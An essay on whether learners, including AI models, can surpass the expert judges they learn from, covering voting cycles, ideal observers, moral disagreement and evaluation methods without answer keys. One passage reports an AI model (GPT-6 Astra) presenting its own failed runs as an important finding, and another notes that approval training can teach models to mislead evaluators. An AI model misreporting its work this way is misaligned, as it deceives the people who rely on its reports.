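Ana and Cai prefer the sonnet to the ballad, Ana and Ben prefer the ballad to the haiku, and Ben and Cai prefer the haiku to the sonnet. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle. Condorcet, who also discovered the jury theorem, discovered that this can happen. Any ranking a learner produces contradicts at least one majority. Of the six possible rankings, only the critics' own three contradict just one, so by this measure the learner can't improve on any critic's ranking.

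Averaging the critics' rankings doesn't help, because each poem's average position is second. A reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula also gives all three poems the same score, because each wins half of its comparisons. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although the critics split two to one.

Such cycles don't always arise. If critics differ only in how long they like a poem to be, and each likes a poem less the further it is from their favourite length, majority votes among an odd number of critics never form a cycle. If the three were doctors ranking patients by how serious their infections are, a cycle would only mean that at least one majority was wrong. A cycle leaves a learner with nothing to match only when the learner's target is the majority view.

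### Properties that depend on how judges respond

A property is *response-dependent* if things have it because suitable judges would respond to them in a certain way. In the general form that Vallentyne (1995) gives in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, something has the property if any being of sort $B$ that encountered it under conditions $C$ would respond in manner $R$. Colour is the usual example. *Response-Dependence Theories* describes one account on which a thing is red if it would look red in suitable conditions. Here $B$ might be people with normal eyesight, $C$ daylight, and $R$ seeing the thing as red.

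Whether a learner can surpass the judges depends on what goes into $B$ and $C$. Suppose a poem is good if today's critics, reading as they actually read, like it. Then the critics as a group can't be wrong about it, so nobody can surpass the group. If $B$ instead contains only idealised critics, every actual critic can be wrong, and a learner might come closer than any of them to the idealised verdict.

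In an intermediate case, the judges would all answer differently under better conditions. Under orange street lights, everyone may see a blue car as black. A learner that calls it blue is right, because the same people would see it as blue in daylight. Similarly, tired reviewers who skim 40 proposals in an evening might all prefer a different proposal if they were rested, and a learner could surpass them by predicting that preference.

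Realists, who believe in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, can also use idealised judges, but they treat the judges' responses as evidence that an action is right, not as what makes it right. Ben-Moshe draws this distinction in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*. It matters if the idealised judges disagree about the trolley. A realist can say that some of them are mistaken, but if their approval makes an action right, there is no further fact for either side to be mistaken about.

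### Hume's true judges

Hume defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of true judges, who have good sense, a delicate taste, practice, experience of comparing many works, and no prejudice. Although he starts from the view that every feeling about a poem is right, because a feeling doesn't represent anything outside itself, he observes that anyone who thought John Ogilby as good a poet as Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as the mountain on Tenerife. He thinks this is because human nature disposes everyone to enjoy much the same qualities, but most people fail to notice them or something distorts their reaction.

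To explain delicacy, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large cask. Both say it is good, but one reports a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong, which shows that the majority was wrong. But the key confirms only that there was iron and leather in the wine, and someone who liked the taste of iron could accept that and still call the wine excellent.

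Hume admits that true judges are hard to find, but he thinks that whether someone has the five qualities is a question of fact. We can find out how many poems a critic has read without knowing which poems are good. Delicacy is harder to check this way, because Hume says the best test for it uses works and principles that nations have admired for ages. A critic or a learner that correctly saw that an admired work was bad would fail this test.

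Even true judges may disagree. Hume suggests that a reader may love Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and Tacitus at 50, and that nobody is at fault when such differences come from age or temperament. He thinks we look "in vain" for a standard in these cases. So a learner could be right that Milton is better than Ogilby, but not that Horace is better than Ovid.

### Whether idealised judges would agree

Ideal observer theory extends this approach to ethics. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an action is right if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine them all, so a description of the observer is "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects that we could hardly find out how such a being would react, and that it isn't clear why its reactions should matter to us.

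Ben-Moshe prefers an observer whom people can construct from ordinary life, an idea he takes from Adam Smith. We learn to see ourselves through the eyes of the people who judge us. When we realise that some of them are misinformed or have a stake in the matter, we imagine a well-informed bystander with no stake in it. At first this bystander applies the standards of our society, and in a slaveholding society may consider only the interests of slaveholders. But a bystander who favours nobody must also consider the interests of the slaves. A learner that condemned slavery would then be right even if every recognised expert in that society defended it.

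*Reflective equilibrium* idealises a process instead of an observer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines it as adjusting principles and particular judgments to each other, in the light of relevant arguments and theories, until they agree. Suppose someone believes we should always save the greater number, but feels that pushing one man to his death to save several others would be wrong. They can change the principle or dismiss the feeling. Two people who start from the same beliefs might choose differently and permanently disagree.

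Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated this with ten agents. Each agent sorted cases described by yes-or-no features, using a rule that accepted any case similar enough to a central example. The agents also had intuitions about some of the cases. When an intuition conflicted with the rule, the agent could dismiss the intuition, postpone the case or change the rule. Every agent reached an equilibrium, but when the ten agents started with different rules, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. Agents that shared a starting rule, considered the cases in the same order and resolved conflicts in similar ways often reached the same equilibrium, but not always. More intuitions led to more disagreement because they gave the agents more occasions to choose differently.

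The simulation shows that people can follow the method correctly and still disagree. It doesn't predict how often people would converge, because its agents never talked to one another and, in many runs, their intuitions were random.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed idealised judgment as a goal for a very powerful AI, which would do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In the simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box B serves his wishes better than doing what he asked.

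Most cases are harder, and Yudkowsky names three difficulties. *Spread* is how unpredictable the idealised wishes are, *muddle* is how far they contradict themselves, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as they are now. People's wishes also have to agree with each other, though a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. If the result is too chaotic to work out, the AI shouldn't guess, and the attempt should fail "visibly and safely". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* likewise limits the goal to whatever most idealised people would predictably want in common. So the proposal allows that some questions have no idealised answer.

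There may be many such questions. The forum post *CEV* argues that agreement becomes harder the further we extrapolate, because people's ideals differ more than their everyday wishes. A reply suggests combining people's wishes first and then extrapolating the result. This might give a different answer from extrapolating first, and we would need a further standard to choose between the two. Ben-Moshe discusses a similar objection to ideal observers. Yudkowsky would base such choices on people's own views about how their wishes should be extrapolated, but those views may conflict too.

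### Whether disagreement shows that there is nothing to be right about

Doctors' disagreement about whether the knee is infected is no reason to doubt that it either is or isn't. Disagreement about ethics may be different because it can persist among people who have the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would continue even under the best conditions human inquirers could hope for. Philosophers are the usual test case because they have training and time and know one another's arguments.

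The anti-realist John Mackie argued in 1977 that moral codes reflect ways of life. On his view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. According to the encyclopedia, this could be true whether or not there are moral facts. The argument is stronger if we also assume that people could discover moral facts if there were any. We would then expect careful people in good conditions to move towards agreement, and their failure to do so would count against realism.

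Realists reply that the conditions have never been that good. Many people disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. Self-interest also makes people resist conclusions that would condemn what they do. Derek Parfit added that non-religious ethics is still young, so it is too early to give up on agreement. Realists can also point to slavery, which people once debated intensely and now almost universally condemn. Enoch notes in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* that realism claims only that some moral truths are objective. A realist can therefore accept that some dilemmas have no right answer.

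These replies are reasonable, but they make realism hard to test, because a realist can blame any remaining disagreement on a bias nobody has identified yet. The claim that a dilemma has no right answer because it is vague also has a problem, since careful people would presumably notice the vagueness and become less sure of their answers, yet they remain confident on the most disputed questions.

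It isn't clear how much disagreement moral realism predicts. *The Argument from Agreement* (Sauer 2019) reverses the usual argument against realism, claiming that if there were moral facts independent of our minds, we should expect a lot of moral disagreement, and that in fact we find little. Until philosophers agree on whether realism predicts much disagreement or little, they can't refute it by measuring how much there is. Persistent disagreement among well-informed people is only weak evidence against a single answer as long as nobody knows whether they would still disagree under ideal conditions.

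Disagreement among experts is a better reason to doubt that anyone knows the right answer than to doubt that there is one. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that your belief isn't knowledge if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. A learner could still have found the right answer. But its answer would be one more opinion in the dispute unless we had reason to think the learner more reliable than the people who disagree with it.

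### Who counts as a moral expert

Many philosophers once thought that their training gave them no special authority on what people ought to do. Peter Singer challenged this view in a short 1972 article, "Moral Experts", arguing that moral philosophers have practice in assessing arguments, a better grasp of moral concepts, and time to think. In a later lecture, Singer (2024) calls the change in moral philosophy since 1969 "startling".

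In *Our Epistemic Superiors in Moral Matters*, Lohmar supports the idea of moral expertise by arguing that we answer a moral question more reliably after we have prepared properly. Moral philosophers have prepared much more than most of us ever will, so they should be more reliable still.

But preparation doesn't guarantee reliability, since an astrologer may also have studied for decades. In *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, Rini discusses the reply that we should trust philosophers' intuitions about ethics as we trust physicists' judgments about physics. Philosophers can't test their intuitions about the trolley problem the way physicists can test their judgments by experiment. Lohmar's argument is therefore more convincing for the parts of a moral question where we can recognise a mistake, such as an invalid argument or a false claim about consequences.

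People are also reluctant to defer on moral questions. It is normal to believe that a knee is infected because a doctor said so, but odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a philosopher said so. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, treats this as a difficulty for realists, who think there are facts in both cases. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers an explanation that doesn't require giving up moral facts. It is also odd to defer to someone no better placed than you to answer a question, and we usually regard each other this way on moral questions. If that is the reason, it would be sensible to defer to a learner we had good grounds to consider more reliable than ourselves.

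### Better by every expert's own standard

Part of the claim that a learner is better than the experts can hold even if the experts don't agree on the target. One output is better than another *by every expert's own standard* if each expert, applying their standard correctly, would rank it higher. Suppose a learner writes a fourth poem, and Ana, Ben and Cai all have good reason by their own standards to prefer it to the sonnet, the ballad and the haiku. It is then better than all three, even though the critics have no majority ranking of those three.

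Experts' first verdicts don't always match their own standards. Hume says to correct a bad critic by stating a principle the critic accepts, giving examples where the critic feels its force, and then proving that it applies to the disputed passage. Similarly, a grant reviewer who thinks every drug trial needs a control group, but didn't notice that a proposal lacks one, has scored it too highly by their own standard. To find such mistakes, a learner needs information about the reviewers' standards in addition to their scores, because behaviour alone doesn't show whether a reviewer made a mistake or has different values.

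This notion ranks some pairs of works and leaves others unranked. Every reviewer would prefer a proposal with a control group to the same proposal without one, but they may never agree on whether a safe project is better than a bold one. Adding experts leaves more pairs unranked. If each expert were equally likely to prefer either of two works, independently of the others, three experts would all agree on a quarter of pairs and ten experts on only one pair in 512. Real experts agree more often because they have similar training and tastes, but one eccentric is enough to leave a pair unranked. Excluding the eccentric requires deciding who counts as an expert.

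Agreement between standards doesn't make an answer correct if there is an independent fact. All five doctors may use a test that misses the infection in this patient's knee, and all the experts in a slaveholding society may have standards that ignore the slaves. But a learner that points out a fever the doctors overlooked has given a better diagnosis by all their standards, whichever side the fever supports. If it finds a mistake in an argument about Emma's diamond that both sides rely on, both can count that as progress even though the dispute isn't settled. The learner might also think of a way to stop the trolley without killing anyone, which would be better by nearly everyone's standard. If the only way to stop it is to push the man, the experts' standards conflict, and neither answer is better than the other by this definition.

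## Testing a claim of superiority without an answer key

People often test a learner by comparing its answers with its judges' answers. If the learner is right where the judges are wrong, this test counts its correct answer as a mistake.

Suppose most labellers are right about 90 of 100 photographs that may or may not show a dog, and a tester uses the majority's labels as the answer key. Four learners take the test:

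| Learner | Correct answers | Score against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 90 |
| Makes 8 mistakes, all on photographs the labellers got right | 92 | 82 |
| Copies the labellers | 90 | 100 |
| Makes the labellers' 10 mistakes and 5 more | 85 | 95 |

The two least accurate learners get the two highest scores, because they make the same mistakes as the key.

An imperfect key is much less harmful if its mistakes are unrelated to the learners'. Suppose other people supply a key that is also right 90% of the time. A learner that is right with probability $x$ then agrees with that key with probability $0.9x+0.1(1-x)$. The four learners' expected scores are 90, 83.6, 82 and 78, which ranks them correctly. But it can be hard to find people whose mistakes are unrelated to the learners'. A second panel of grant reviewers from the same field, for example, will probably overrate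 the same fashionable topics as the first.

### A consensus that few annotators match

In 2020, researchers from Google, Stanford and Amazon released GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that people had tagged with 28 emotion categories. A tag entered the final dataset only if at least two annotators had chosen it. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, gives the example "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five people tagged it as follows:

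- excitement and joy
- approval and relief
- admiration
- gratitude
- approval and desire

The official answer is therefore "approval", which three of the five had not chosen.

A common score for such tasks is F1, which combines precision (the share of someone's tags that are in the key) with recall (the share of the key's tags that they chose):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

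On this comment, the two people who included "approval" have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so they score 0.67. The other three score 0. A model that answers only "approval" scores 1 and beats all five people who produced the key.

Kucharski compared the annotators with the consensus across the dataset and found that most of them matched it poorly. A language model that the dataset's makers had trained on the consensus scored 0.46, higher than 87% of the annotators. But the model may only have learned which tags tend to pass the two-vote rule. It did badly at first on other collections of emotion labels, and improved after further training on their labels.

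The model is better than most annotators at matching the consensus, but its score is weak evidence that it is better at identifying what the writer felt, because nobody asked the writers. Unlike the merit of a poem, a writer's feelings would have been fairly easy to check for new comments.

### Answers that contradict each other

Some mistakes are visible without any key. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ask a model $f$ several related questions whose correct answers must fit together. If a relation $P$ holds between the questions, a relation $Q$ must hold between the answers:

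$$P(x_1,x_2,\ldots)\Rightarrow Q(f(x_1),f(x_2),\ldots)$$

The probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't must sum to 100%. Suppose a learner gives a research project a 70% chance of success and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of failure. The answers are 30 points too high in total, so at least one of them is wrong by 15 points or more. We can tell this without knowing anything about the project.

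Fluri and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the leading OpenAI models of 2023. The two probabilities added up to more than 120% or less than 80% in 52.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4. They also had GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but would have granted it to someone with a worse criminal record and otherwise identical details.

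But failing these checks doesn't refute a claim of superiority. The chess program Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any person. If White and Black exchange positions, the player to move has the same prospects, but in 0.4% of 400,000 positions Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. In one position from a master's game, its estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to zero after Black played the move Leela had recommended. Human players presumably make more of these mistakes than Leela does.

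Passing consistency checks proves even less, because a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still useless. A forecaster who answers "50%" to every question gives probabilities that sum to 100% and don't depend on the wording. The answers also satisfy Bayes' rule, which requires $P(A|B)P(B)=P(B|A)P(A)$, since both sides are 0.25.

Developers can also make a model pass one check without making it more consistent in general. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large violations of the rule that the two probabilities must add up to 100% fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But large differences between its answers to rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and large violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

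A funder could still use such checks on a model that scores proposals. Rewording a proposal shouldn't change its score, and adding a control group to a proposed drug trial shouldn't lower its score. To support a claim that the model is better than the reviewers, the funder would have to run the same checks on the reviewers, since people are inconsistent too.

### Judges with more time or information

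When a learner and its judges disagree, a tester can ask someone better placed to decide. Suppose a learner and ordinary reviewers disagree about which proposal is better in each of 100 pairs. A panel then spends a week on each pair, with access to the applicants' raw data but without knowing who preferred which proposal. It sides with the learner 65 times.

If the panel is right 80% of the time, whichever side it should favour, we can estimate the share of pairs, $x$, on which the learner was right:

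$$0.8x+0.2(1-x)=0.65$$

This gives $x=0.75$, so the learner was probably right on about 75 of the 100 pairs. The panel's mistakes made the learner look less accurate than it was.

The funder can learn something useful without knowing the 80% figure. If the panel is right more often than not, and its mistakes don't favour either side, a clear majority for the learner means the learner was usually right. The second condition is harder to meet. If the panel and the reviewers both overrate fashionable topics, the panel will side with the reviewers too often.

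A stronger AI model can sometimes serve as the better-informed judge. In *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis*, Luthra, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested systems that store corrections for a language model to use later. Several of the researchers work at Sublime Security, which sells an AI agent for screening emails and rarely finds out whether the agent's decisions were right. The team gave a smaller model at most 20 corrections from a larger one and measured how much closer its answers came to the larger model's. On three security tasks with known answers, the gain in agreement correlated with the gain in accuracy.

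Agreement with a larger model is a sensible measure of progress towards a better judge. It stops working when the learner catches up, because a learner that surpasses the larger model will agree with it less.

### Blind comparisons in ethics and writing

In a blind comparison, people evaluate work without knowing whether a person or an AI system produced it, so they can't mark it up or down because of its source.

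*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from the language model GPT-4o with advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But the study measured how good the advice seemed to members of the public. They could have been responding to a warmer tone or a clearer structure, and they might have missed a consideration that an ethicist would have thought decisive.

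The choice of evaluators can change the result. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with graduate training and three AI systems to imitate the styles of 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. In blind comparisons by 159 readers, when the AI systems worked only from instructions and examples, experts strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers' preferences were mixed. The experts' odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and a lower number favours the human writers.

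The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. The experts now preferred the AI passages, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. The preference for quality is fairly modest, and the award-winning authors did not write the human passages. The imitations were also short, so the study did not test whether the AI could sustain a plot over a whole novel.

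### Being preferred and being better

For some targets, preference is the only thing to measure. If a "better" poem means one that experienced readers like more, a large enough blind comparison by such readers settles which of two poems is better.

When the goal is something other than being preferred, a preference is only evidence of success, and its strength depends on whether the evaluators can detect what matters. A reader can tell that a sentence is clumsy, but not that a cited experiment never took place. Preference is especially weak evidence when a model was trained to win approval, because that training can teach it to mislead its evaluators.

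One test, the Remote Labor Index, covers freelance projects such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with professional work that a client has already paid for. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the index began. These figures count ties as successes, so the share of projects on which the model did better may be much smaller.

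The research group Epoch AI grades models by the standards it applies to its own employees. In an October 2026 trial that Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would, worked without help and had one attempt.

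In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or returned every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, which might well have impressed someone who read only the write-up.

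The overall result was the same for newer models. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a top benchmark score did not guarantee acceptable work.

Epoch's method can show that a model is worse than the staff, but not that it is better, because a score of 100% means only that the work is acceptable. Before the October results, Epoch dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. The remaining tasks are useful for finding what models can't yet do, but they understate how much of Epoch's work a model can take over.

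### AI systems as judges

Hand grading is slow, so developers often have a language model judge the work instead. They can correct some of the model's bias by having people grade a small sample. If the model approves 80% of answers, and the sample indicates that it wrongly rejects one correct answer in nine, the developer can adjust the estimate of how many answers are correct.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no method of correcting the judge's scores can reduce the number of true human labels needed by more than half.

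An example with yes-or-no questions shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the model and the judge are each right about 90 of 100 questions. The judge is most useful if it catches all ten of the model's mistakes. But it must make ten mistakes of its own somewhere, so it rejects ten correct answers as well:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 80 | 10 |
| Model is wrong | 0 | 10 |

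Only half of the rejections are justified. With an unlimited supply of AI verdicts, the developer needs only $1-\rho^2$ times as many true labels for the same precision, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. Here $\rho^2$ is about 0.44, so the developer needs about 556 labels instead of 1,000. If the model and the judge both have accuracy $p$, this factor is at least $1/(2p)$, so the AI verdicts can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

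The limit applies when someone claims that a new model is better than all earlier ones, because any available judge is then probably weaker than the new model. The saving is also only a share of the true labels that the developer would otherwise need, so a developer who has none can't correct the judge this way.

Luthra and colleagues found experimentally that a judge about as strong as the model under test gave no usable indication of whether the model had improved.

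AI judges can still be useful for finding bad work. In 2026, National Taiwan University ran a contest in which AI systems made teaching videos for a described student, such as a seventh-grader who had never studied genetics. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77 teams submitted 1,612 videos in the main round. An AI judge scored each video from 1 to 5 for accuracy, logic, suitability for the student and presentation. The scores separated many weak or irrelevant entries from the rest, and 59 people recruited online then compared the ten highest-scoring teams.

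Among those ten, the judge's ranking had a correlation of −0.17 with the people's. The people ranked the judge's two favourites eighth and last, and the judge had ranked the people's favourite fourth. A panel of teachers, school principals and professors later ranked the last three teams and chose the same winner as the online raters.

The AI judge gave the ten teams average scores between about 4.47 and 4.66, so small differences decided their order. Some criteria applied to almost every video in the same way, so they didn't separate the teams. The correlation is also based on only ten teams, all chosen because the judge had scored them highly. Even a fairly good judge would agree less with people within such a narrow group than across all 77 teams. But someone who wants to know which system is best needs the judge to be accurate within that group.

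The judge and the online raters disagreed most about a system that made no videos and instead searched a library of 257 existing ones for the best match. The AI judge scored it below the other two reference systems, mainly because its videos often missed part of the requested topic. Yet online raters preferred it in six of nine comparisons with ScaffoldAI, which had come second in the online ranking. A teaching video is meant to help a student learn, but the contest didn't measure learning, and raters may prefer an incomplete lesson that teaches less. The disagreement looks like the judge's mistake if human preference is the standard, as Lin and colleagues assume.

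### Similar questions with hidden answers

A tester can use questions with known answers and hide the answers from both the learner and the experts. For example, a funder could take sound grant proposals and plant a mistake in some of them, such as a sample too small to detect the expected effect. The funder would then know which proposals contained a mistake, even without knowing how much merit any of them had.

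In such a test, only the cases where one side is right and the other is wrong help show which is better. Suppose the learner and an expert each examine 100 proposals and differ on 20, and the learner is right on 15 of those. If they were equally good, the learner would do at least this well about 2% of the time, so the result is fairly strong evidence that the learner is better at finding planted mistakes. Being right on 12 of the 20 would be weak evidence, since the learner would do at least that well by chance about a quarter of the time.

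The next step is to assume that the learner is also better on questions without known answers. This is reasonable if both sets of questions need the same skill. For example, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, which is a reason to take their forecasts on similar unresolved questions seriously. But questions with known answers are rarely a random sample. They tend to be the ones that somebody found a way to answer, and tests that use planted mistakes cover only the kinds of mistake that the testers thought of. A human reviewer may be worse than the learner at spotting small samples but much better at recognising an idea that will matter in ten years.

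A model can be good at finding errors in a proposal but bad at judging questions of value. It may find every statistical error, for example, and still give too little weight to patients with rare diseases.

### Training on the past

Another test uses questions that experts once got wrong. A developer trains a learner only on texts written before a certain date and checks whether it reaches conclusions that experts accepted only later. In 1950, for instance, most geologists rejected the idea that continents move, but most accepted it by the end of the 1960s. If a learner trained on texts up to 1950 concluded that continents move, it would have been right where most of its judges were wrong.

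One such success would prove little, because the tester chose the question knowing how it turned out. Suppose the test instead covers 200 claims that most experts accepted in 1950, 20 of which experts have since abandoned. A learner that rejects everything catches all 20, but also rejects the 180 claims that experts still accept. A learner that rejects 30 claims, including 12 of the abandoned ones, has done much better than chance, since 30 random rejections would include only about three of them. To pass the strong test of beating the best judge, it would also have to do better than the scientists who already dissented in 1950.

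What the learner had read also matters. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, so a learner trained on texts up to 1950 would probably have seen his argument. Recognising that a minority is right is the ability a funder needs when reviewers disagree, but it is different from finding an answer that nobody has proposed.

It is hard to keep later knowledge out of such tests. A scan of an old book may include a modern introduction, and even the choice of which old books to digitise reflects what later readers found important. A current model told to answer as if it were 1950 has still learned what happened next. Training a new model on old texts avoids this, but far less text survives from before 1950 than a current model trains on. If the new model fails, it may be because it had too little training text to become capable, rather than because learners can't surpass their judges.

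The test also assumes that the later view is the better one. This is easy to defend for continental drift, since satellites now measure the movement. For moral questions, it depends on whether opinion has improved. If a learner trained on texts from a slaveholding society condemned slavery, it would have anticipated what nearly everyone now believes. Most people would count that in its favour because they are confident that slavery is wrong, not because later opinion agreed with it.

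We often can't be that confident about literature. A learner that predicted later readers' opinion of Bunyan and Addison would pass the test today but fail it if critics returned to Hume's view.
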